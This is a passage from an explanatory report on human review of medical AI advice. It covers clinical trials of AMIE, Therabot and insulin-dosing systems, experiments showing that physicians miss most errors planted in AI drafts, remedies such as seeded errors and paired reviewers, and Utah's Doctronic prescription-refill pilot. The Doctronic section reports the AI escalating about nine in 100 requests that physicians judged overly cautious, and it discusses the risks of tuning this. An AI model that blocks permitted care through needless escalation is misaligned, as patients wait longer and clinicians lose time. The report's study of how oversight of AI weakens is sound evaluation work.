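Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a later version of AMIE with 100 adults at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version gave patients a list of possible diagnoses without prior human approval and told them to discuss it with their doctor.

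A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen and could interrupt it if someone was at risk of harm, the AI caused serious distress, the conversation could cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. This takes more labour than an approval gate because the physician has to be present for the whole conversation.

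The supervisors never stopped a conversation. By the rule of three, up to 3% of similar conversations could need stopping, and the true figure could be higher if the supervisors missed problems. The supervisors also made three remarks to patients that a count of stops leaves out. One was a question about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

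The study provides some evidence of how AMIE performs on its own, because no one edited its diagnoses. Researchers checked the medical records of 98 patients eight weeks after their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the first one listed was right in 56%.

AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which the researchers kept from patients and their doctors. Physicians who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record. They also received AMIE's summary before the appointment, so their plans were not fully independent of AMIE's work. Since no patient followed AMIE's plans, the study can't show what would happen if an app sent such plans to patients.

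The study had several other protections. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and people who were pregnant or had mental health complaints were excluded. Even so, one pregnancy-related case and one mental health case were discovered only during the chat, because the patients wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. A health app that sorts users by their opening request could make the same mistake. Nearly all the patients also saw a doctor within days, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, the doctor had not had a chance to read AMIE's summary.

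The study had no group of patients who used AMIE without a supervisor, so it can't measure what the supervisors added. Patients may also have behaved differently because they knew a physician was watching.

### Therabot: supervision after the message arrives

Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, in a trial published in NEJM AI in March 2025. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Of these, 106 had access to Therabot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. For all three conditions, their symptoms improved more than those of people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic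 Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

Therabot was under what this report calls after-the-fact review, with staff able to step in quickly. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of the research, reports that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies, but they did not approve each one before it was sent. Brodeur and colleagues describe staff contacting patients after an inappropriate reply, which would have been unnecessary if staff had held each reply until they approved it.

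Staff intervened 28 times, according to *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025). Fifteen interventions were for safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 were for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Staff may have missed other inappropriate replies.

The trial is better evidence on whether an unsupervised Therabot would help people than on whether it would be safe. Twenty-eight interventions among 106 people probably can't account for most of the average improvement in symptoms, but they could have prevented a suicide. Without staff, a suicidal user would have to rely on the app's automatic safeguards or seek help elsewhere, and no one would correct the app's medical advice.

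The waiting list is also a low standard for comparison. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional, but comparing the results of treatment would require a trial with a group treated by therapists.

Other mental health studies have used less supervision. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a clinician reviewed only the conversations that set off an automated alert. Alerts came from 8% of participants, none of whom needed an urgent phone call. However, the study excluded people at higher risk, and a clinician who reads only flagged conversations can't tell how many dangerous ones the alert system missed.

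*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports that researchers read all the AI-generated text from a trial of the chatbot Woebot after the trial ended, and found no failures of the chatbot's predefined guardrails. Such a check can measure how the AI behaves, but it comes too late to protect participants and covers only the failures that the researchers defined in advance.

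Most studies in the review of mental health chatbots reported no human monitoring during treatment. A difference between their results and Therabot's could have many causes besides supervision, because the studies used different chatbots and treated different people.

### Insulin: from approving doses to approving rules

Insulin dosing is a useful test of automated advice because its effect on blood glucose can be measured. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low. Researchers have also studied automated dosing for longer than they have studied medical chatbots.

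One early system adjusted insulin pump settings. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, its adjustments agreed with physicians' adjustments about as closely as physicians agreed with each other, and physicians then used it to help treat adults for 12 weeks. *Comparison of Insulin Dose Adjustments Made by Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support Systems* (2022), which covers a later system, surveyed 20 physicians on the same 17 cases. Utah's reporting process calls for comparing human decisions with each other in this way.

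Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020) reported a larger trial, ADVICE4U, in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*. The participants were 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. For six months, half had their doses adjusted with an AI system and half by physicians. According to *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, the AI system was non-inferior to the physicians at keeping glucose in the target range, meaning its result was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The AI group also had fewer severe adverse events.

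*Artificial intelligence-driven therapeutics for disease modification in type 1 diabetes* describes the ADVICE4U doses as automated adjustments every three weeks. It is unclear from this description whether a physician approved each adjustment, and so whether the trial tested the AI alone or together with its reviewers. Either way, the trial did not compare the same AI with and without review.

A clinician can also approve the rules for changing a dose instead of each change. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues tested this in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023) with 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who took a long-acting insulin once a day. For half, a clinician chose a starting dose, a target range for morning glucose and rules for adjusting the dose. A voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker then asked for the patient's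 readings each day and applied those rules. Clinicians could follow the data online and change the rules. The other half received usual care.

Patients with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose. Fewer than half of the usual-care group had reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. At that point, 81% of the assistant group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The assistant group had 11 milder episodes and the usual-care group had 10. In the assistant group, the assistant lowered the dose each time without a clinician's help.

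Most of the benefit probably came from changing doses more often. The assistant changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 times in usual care. If a clinician had needed to approve each change, the 16 patients with the assistant would have generated about 117 approvals in eight weeks, and any delay would have left patients on the wrong dose for longer. In practice, clinicians changed the settings once for each of four patients.

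This arrangement worked because the rules were fixed, so a clinician could know in advance what dose the assistant would give for any set of readings, and AI handled only the conversation. No one can approve a language model's advice in advance like this, because its next answer may be new. But a diet app could let a dietitian approve fixed rules for changing a client's calorie target and use a language model only to collect the food log and explain the result.

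In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 hospital patients in China with type 2 diabetes to have their insulin doses set by an AI system or by senior physicians for five days. Physicians approved each of the AI's doses, which they reviewed on their morning rounds and could change. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the physician group, which met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. No one had severe low blood sugar.

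The reviewers adopted 752 of the AI's 760 recommendations (98.9%), a rate that would meet Legion's first pass mark of 98% but narrowly miss its second of 99%. Because the reviewers changed only eight doses, the glucose results were probably close to what the AI would have achieved alone on that ward. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence about the AI's average performance there, even though it formally tested the AI with a reviewer. But Ying and colleagues did not test whether those eight changes prevented harm, caused it or made no difference.

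Patients can also act as reviewers. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which 33 adults with type 1 diabetes used both an AI dose calculator and a standard one. They accepted 78.7% of the AI's mealtime doses and 93.5% of the standard calculator's, and the AI did not improve their glucose control. The AI's doses may have been no better, or the patients may have undone the benefit by changing them. The trial can't show which, because it tested the AI only with patients reviewing its doses.

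Other recent results are more favourable. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* tested an app that recommended new insulin doses each week. For 12 weeks, 84 adults with type 1 diabetes used either the app or a standard calculator. The app lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over several months, by 0.4 percentage points more than the calculator did. This suggests that the app's advice helped, but it doesn't show whether a clinician's approval would have made the advice better or worse.

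### How to test what a reviewer adds

Many trials test whether AI improves on what clinicians already do. For example, Ying and colleagues cite a trial of d-Nav, an insulin-dosing device, in which health professionals who used the device controlled patients' glucose better than those who didn't. To find out whether human approval is worth keeping, researchers have to use the same AI in both groups and add a human reviewer to only one.

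Such a trial has to be large if errors are uncommon. In the earlier example, reviewers who caught a third of the errors cut the share of wrong recommendations from 3% to 2%. A trial that randomly assigned cases to review or no review would need about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Trials with 100 or 200 patients are much too small to detect it reliably.

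Vedadi and colleagues graded each recommendation before and after review. This design requires fewer cases because each recommendation is compared with itself. In 1,000 cases with the same error rates, reviewers would correct about 10 of the 30 errors. Graders could examine each correction and find any good advice that the reviewers had made worse. Researchers can also plant errors so that they know the right answer for each test case.

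Before-and-after grading doesn't measure the effects of waiting. A reviewer may correct a dose but delay it by a day, and only a study that follows patients can show whether the correction was worth the delay. A service could randomly assign low-risk cases to human approval before the recommendation is sent or to human review afterward on the same day, then compare errors, delays and health outcomes between the two groups. A person would still check every user's case.

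Utah's pilots move a whole group of cases from one stage to the next. If harm rises after prior human approval ends, the cause could be its removal, a change in the software or a different mix of patients. Randomly assigning cases to the old or new stage during the first weeks would help separate these causes, but the service would have to keep enough reviewers to run both stages at once.

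## Experiments on reviewers: how many errors they catch and what helps

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers usually plant errors in the AI's advice. In these experiments, clinicians who review or use the advice miss many of its errors, even when they have long experience or special training in AI.

### Planted errors in patient messages

The experiment closest to an approval gate is by Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft of the reply. The physicians could edit a draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

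- a typo in the name of a medicine;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one corrected all four errors, and only five noticed the problem with the advice for the child.

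Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65 to 75%) failed to fix each error adequately. So for each error, between 20% and 40% of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in. A service that counts edits as disagreement would log those cases as evidence of careful review.

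Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. Omissions might still be slightly harder to catch, since nothing on the screen looks wrong, but the study included only four errors, too few to reveal a small difference.

The physicians missed most of the errors, yet afterwards 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. A service therefore can't rely on its reviewers' impressions to judge whether the AI is safe.

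### Wrong advice on diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

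| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they occurred, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

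The trial compares bad AI advice with good AI advice and has no group without AI, so it can't show how the physicians would have done alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. Its 46 physicians working in dermatology answered each question unaided, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

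In 48 instances the physician had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. They kept it in 23 of the 25 instances where they judged that no citation supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. Because the physicians rated the citations themselves, Chanda and colleagues can't prove that the citations changed their minds. Finding a wrong answer convincing may also make its sources look better. Still, if an app adds references to its drafts to help reviewers, they may find its wrong drafts harder to reject.

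A third study is more favourable to doctors. Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) gave nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, fluent explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and cut it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for wrong advice. Medical students fell between the two groups. Many consumer apps use coaches as reviewers, and a coach may judge clinical questions more like a layperson than a physician.

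### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias explains part of this. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest measurement of it comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the 82.3% fell to 45.5%. These readers could grade most mammograms correctly, so lack of knowledge can't account for the drop.

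Attention also falls during long periods of monitoring. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reporting the rare steps that were twice as long. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Biro and colleagues suggest that it may have affected their physicians, because most of the drafts were fine. However, reviewing eighteen messages is a short task. Mackworth's volunteers also had nothing to do between signals and could not set the pace, while a reviewer reads, edits and decides, and can stop for a minute.

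Reviewers are more likely to miss rare errors, even when they are fresh. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one in a hundred did, they missed 30%. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find. The same habits would make a reviewer skim drafts and ignore slight doubts, though reading a message is a different task from searching a picture.

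A draft also acts as an anchor, a starting point that keeps later judgments close to it. Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not depend on trust in machines, so a colleague's draft could have the same effect. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, and Columbia DBMI reports that this was true of physicians too. The case of the child with ketoacidosis shows how this can happen at an approval gate. Vomiting fits a stomach virus, so a physician who reads the draft first already has an explanation before considering other causes.

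Time pressure is the mechanism with the least direct evidence. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice and a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. The time limit did not increase this rate, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. Lack of time may matter more when checking is slow. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI the harder its output is to verify. A reviewer with two minutes can check a drug's spelling, but probably can't go through a year of laboratory results to see whether the dose still makes sense.

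### How a better AI can make its reviewer worse

Several of these mechanisms get stronger as the AI improves. A reviewer who finds fewer errors trusts the AI more, expects less from searching for them and gets less practice at recognising them. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so users receive wrong advice 2% of the time. The company then installs a model that is wrong in only 2.5% of cases. If the reviewers' catch rate falls to 20%, users still receive wrong advice 2% of the time.

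A drop that steep is an extreme case. In the experiment with the cluttered pictures, missed tools fell from 3.5% of all pictures to 0.3% as tools became rarer, because the miss rate rose much more slowly than the frequency of tools fell. Reviewers who already miss two-thirds of errors, like Biro's physicians, can at worst miss the remaining third too. If a new model cut errors by more than a third, fewer would therefore reach users even if these reviewers stopped catching any.

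The approval step becomes less valuable. In the example, reviewers at first remove errors from 3% of recommendations and later from only 0.5%, for the same amount of work. If they never object to correct advice, the agreement rate rises from 97% to 99.5%. If reviewers had stayed as alert as before, it would have risen only to 98.5%, so two-fifths of the apparent improvement comes from reviewers missing more errors.

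### From a simulation to a working queue

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in a mature service. The AI was wrong in 22% of the cases Biro and colleagues used, 30% of Dratsch's later mammograms and half of the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan. A reviewer who takes two minutes a case reviews 240 in an eight-hour day. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer sees two or three errors a day, and an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases comes up about every two months. Given the evidence about rare targets, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors in such a queue than in the laboratory.

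Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when fewer cases have cancer. The study did not involve AI. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

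In other ways, physicians working through a real queue are better placed to catch errors than participants in a simulation. They have more reason to be careful, because they can harm a real patient and be sued for it, and they may also know the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, so the physicians don't seem to have copied the AI's assessments. But they also met their patients, which a reviewer in an app does not, and the comparison of notes did not measure whether anybody noticed the chatbot's errors.

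Clinicians also ignore AI drafts when they can. In the NYU study, they ignored about four-fifths of them. They could use the good ones and write the rest themselves. Reviewers at an approval gate don't have that choice, because they have to decide on every draft.

Human review can work very well when errors are frequent. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinics, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who find a serious error in most documents have good reason to keep looking. Human approval is therefore probably most effective in a service's first weeks, when the AI is at its worst, and a catch rate measured then may overstate the rate a year later.

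### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become less able to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at several centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared procedures done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those procedures before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), as HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports.

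The study was observational, so the doctors' exposure to AI may not have caused the decline. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways between the two periods, or the clinics could have become busier. A comparison with clinics that never introduced AI would have been more convincing. Doctors who were used to AI may also have paid less attention on the days without it, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

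Not all studies have found the same result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about a study by Okumura and colleagues of doctors who used similar software, calls the results a reassuring signal. Spotting a growth on a moving image during a colonoscopy is also very different from judging a meal plan, as a dietitian does.

Skill loss matters most for a service that plans to restore its approval gate after an incident. If its clinicians have spent a year approving drafts or checking a 5% sample, the same number of reviewers may catch fewer errors than before. Writing some replies from scratch each week would keep them in practice, and the service could compare those replies with the AI's.

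### Remedies and how far they have evidence

Few of the proposed remedies have had a trial with clinicians reviewing AI advice. The others come from jobs with a similar problem.

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with physicians, with mixed results |
| Warnings about doubtful answers | A randomized trial with physicians in 2026 |
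| Two independent reviewers | Breast screening, where it is routine; little on AI advice |
| Seeded errors | Clinical studies use them to measure reviewers; airports use them to keep reviewers alert |
| Feedback on misses | Laboratory watchkeeping and search tasks |
| Limits on workload | Laboratory watchkeeping and airport screening |
| Pay that does not reward speed | Economic reasoning |

#### Judging first

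If a draft anchors the reviewer, hiding it until the reviewer has formed a view should help. The order effect that Xu and colleagues found supports this. The benefit may be limited, though, since the physicians in the dermatology study always answered first and still gave up more than a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis over conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). That result is an average across cases, but evaluating an approval gate requires results for the cases where the AI is wrong. Cognitive forcing, an older method that teaches people to stop and question their first idea, did not reduce diagnostic errors in a 2014 trial with medical students cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026).

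Judging first also uses up much of the time that the AI saves, since a reviewer who has to write a full reply before seeing the draft no longer needs the draft. A quicker version would show the patient's message, ask two short questions, such as how urgent it is and what else the reviewer would want to know, and then open the draft. A physician who had written "could she be pregnant?" about the nauseous patient would be unlikely to approve a draft about diet. The service could require this step only for riskier subjects or for a random share of cases.

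*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers make an independent judgment first, then give a reason whether they agree or disagree. Most review screens make approval a single click and ask for an explanation only after a rejection, so rejecting takes more effort than approving. Requiring a reason for both would even out the effort, at least until reviewers start pasting the same sentence into every case.

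#### Warnings and highlights

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numeric rating averaged from the judgments of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

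This useful gain is about half the size of the loss that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial in Pakistan, although the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The physicians received both kinds of cue together, so it is unclear which one helped. Half of the recommendations were also wrong, so there were many errors for the lights to flag. In a service where 1% are wrong, most warnings could be false alarms, and reviewers might learn to ignore them.

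Highlighting doubtful passages in a draft can't reveal an omission, because there is no passage to highlight. Fox and colleagues tested how well language models find omissions in clinical notes by removing known facts from accurate notes. Shown a flawed note and the accurate original, the models identified the flawed one in 79 to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when content was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question made little difference. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. The best version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

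Suppose the checker performed similarly on an app's 10,000 daily drafts, 1% of which left out something important. It would flag 37 of those 100 faulty drafts and about 614 sound ones. Roughly one flagged draft in 18 would contain an error, compared with one in 100 across the whole queue, so it would make sense for reviewers to spend extra time on the flagged drafts. But the other 63 faulty drafts would not be flagged, and reviewers might read them with even less suspicion.

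Explanations are a weaker safeguard than they appear. *AI Consilium* reports that Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. A green light on a wrong answer could do the same harm as a citation supporting it.

#### Two independent reviewers

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and Nolla's pilot in Utah requires two physicians to approve each acne prescription. If each reviewer catches a third of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss four in nine, so the pair catches 56%. This is a large improvement for twice the labour, but the pair still misses almost half of the errors.

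Reviewers' misses are usually correlated. Two physicians who read the same persuasive draft are likely to be misled by the same sentence, and if they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues, about people and language models, that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The best partner for a physician may therefore be a pharmacist, who looks for different things. A second model could also help if its errors differ from those of the model that wrote the draft.

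The two reviewers have to work separately. If the second can see that the first has approved, both the AI's recommendation and that approval can anchor the second reviewer's judgment, and each reviewer may count on the other to read carefully. A service could limit the extra work by using pairs only for high-risk advice.

#### Seeded errors and feedback

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb. To keep them alert, the X-ray software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener it was a test. The airport can then measure each screener's catch rate, and screeners have more targets to find and learn at once about any miss. Mackworth had found that his volunteers kept up their performance much better when told after each signal whether they were right. Wolfe and colleagues later reported that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback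 helped people find rare targets afterwards.

A health service could plant errors in its review queue in the same way. For a reviewer who handles 240 cases a day, five planted errors would add about 2% to the day's work. After 20 working days, the service would have 100 results, enough to estimate that reviewer's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Clinical researchers have used planted errors and planted cancers to measure performance, but no one has tested whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers of AI advice alert for months.

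Seeding errors is harder in text than in baggage screening. The seeded errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. A good source is logged drafts in which somebody caught a serious mistake, with the names and details changed. The system must also keep seeded errors from reaching users, even when a reviewer approves them. Too many seeds could make reviewers overly suspicious, and their false objections would delay good advice.

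Planted errors give reviewers feedback only on the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. To give them feedback on real misses, a second clinician has to recheck a random sample of approved drafts. If 2% of approvals are wrong and the second clinician is thorough, 100 rechecks will find about two misses. Reviewers learn slowly this way, but the misses include errors nobody expected, and the service can use them to design better planted errors.

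#### Workload and pay

European rules generally limit airport screeners to about 20 minutes of viewing X-ray images before a break from the screen. If reviewers for a health app alternated 20 minutes of review with 10 minutes of something else, 10,000 daily cases would require about 63 shifts instead of 42. Less of the added staff time would be lost if reviewers spent those 10 minutes on useful work, such as calling patients. It is uncertain whether breaks would raise the catch rate, because reviewing messages is less monotonous than watching a dial.

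A cap on cases per hour addresses time pressure more directly. Without one, a company can respond to a growing queue by letting each review get shorter, and its agreement rate will not show that the reviews have become worse. With a cap, the queue grows instead, which managers notice. A cap does not guarantee careful review, since a reviewer can still skim a draft and then wait for the next one.

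The way reviewers are paid can undermine every other remedy. A reviewer who earns $1 a case makes $30 an hour at two minutes per case and $60 at one minute, and loses nothing by missing an error that no one discovers. An hourly wage removes the incentive to rush, unless managers set a daily quota that has the same effect. A bonus for each error caught would reward needless objections to good advice. Companies could avoid both problems by paying by the hour and judging reviewers on seeded errors, with correct cases mixed in to count false objections. But this would cost more per case, and a company that wants to stop requiring human approval soon has little reason to pay for reviewers who find more errors.

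## Records from services in use

Unlike researchers who plant errors, the operators of a running service usually don't know which advice is wrong, so their records mainly show what reviewers decided and which complaints arrived. One of the few such records that outsiders can examine comes from the approval gate in Doctronic's Utah pilot. In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months.

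### Doctronic's first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the main results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work. Physicians judged both kinds of decision. The results per 100 requests are roughly as follows.

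| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew: 72 | 66 | 6, where the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate: 28 | 19 | 9, where the physician found the AI overly cautious |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic's AI recommended, 69% of its escalations and about 85% of all its decisions. If physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the nine overly cautious escalations, they would have accepted about three-quarters of the renewals from a program that renewed everything. The AI's renewals had a higher acceptance rate, so its interview and checks did pick out many of the doubtful requests.

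Doctronic's own contract sets no numerical pass mark, but the result would still fail Legion Health's first pass mark of more than 98%. Neither outlet gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. But even if physicians had judged only 100 recommended renewals, the 95% interval would run from about 84% to 95%, entirely below Legion's mark.

The cases may also provide less evidence than 250 independent cases would, because some patients account for several of them. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If each patient renewed three, 250 prescriptions would come from about 83 people. A patient who forgot to mention one fact could then cause three mistaken approvals.

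A physician may ask for a laboratory result even when the prescription is not dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none of the disagreements ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. This is reassuring about the kind of error involved, but Doctronic supplied the analyses and the office had received only two monthly reports. Without the approval step, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would lead to a renewal that the first physician would have held back.

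### How 91% became 97%

The data sheet also includes a higher figure: in 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician thought it appropriate to renew on the information the AI had gathered. A second physician looked at the case when the first asked for more information.

A second physician reviewed only the disagreements, so agreement could only rise. If physicians objected to 9% of renewals at random, a second physician would clear 91% of those objections, and agreement would rise above 99% regardless of how good the AI was. In Utah the second physician upheld about a third of the objections, far more than 9%. The first physicians therefore seem to have had real doubts about particular cases, unless the second ones deferred to them.

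No second physician reviewed the renewals that the first approved, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how many both would have approved. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned nine, and the second upheld three of those objections and overruled six. If the two were equally strict, the second would also have questioned about six of the renewals that the first approved, leaving about 85 approved by both.

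The same AI and the same physicians could thus produce an agreement rate of 97% if a renewal counts as acceptable when either physician approves it, 91% if the measure relies on one physician, or 85% if both must approve. A service that wants to stop requiring human approval should have to choose one of these measures before it sees the results.

This estimate also implies that two physicians would agree with each other on 88% of the renewals, slightly less often than one physician agreed with the AI. The State of Utah similarly claims in slides that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. If so, the 9% disagreement with the AI is no more than physicians would have had with a colleague. But the slides give no figures, and seeing the AI's recommendation first tends to raise agreement with it.

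The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which gains from a high agreement rate. They still questioned one renewal in eleven, but an outsider can't tell whether the renewals they approved were sound or the reviews were lenient. The state has started an independent evaluation, which will be most useful if it rechecks a random sample of the approved renewals as well as the disputed ones.

### What to do about overcaution

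The nine overly cautious escalations in every 100 requests add little to Doctronic's workload while a physician sees every case anyway. Once the AI can issue renewals alone, each of these escalations takes up extra physician time. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. By contrast, the state, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, calls overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" and says "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

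Tuning is risky because the AI put the nine unnecessary escalations in the same group as 19 that physicians thought were right. If a looser setting released all nine along with four of the 19, the number of renewals physicians would have objected to would rise from six to ten in every 100 requests. Patients would wait less, and the share of requests the AI approved would rise from 72% to 85%, so a manager who watched only those two measures would see an improvement. The tuned version should therefore go through its own period of physician approval, since the physicians' record covers only the cautious version.

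### What the reviewers couldn't see

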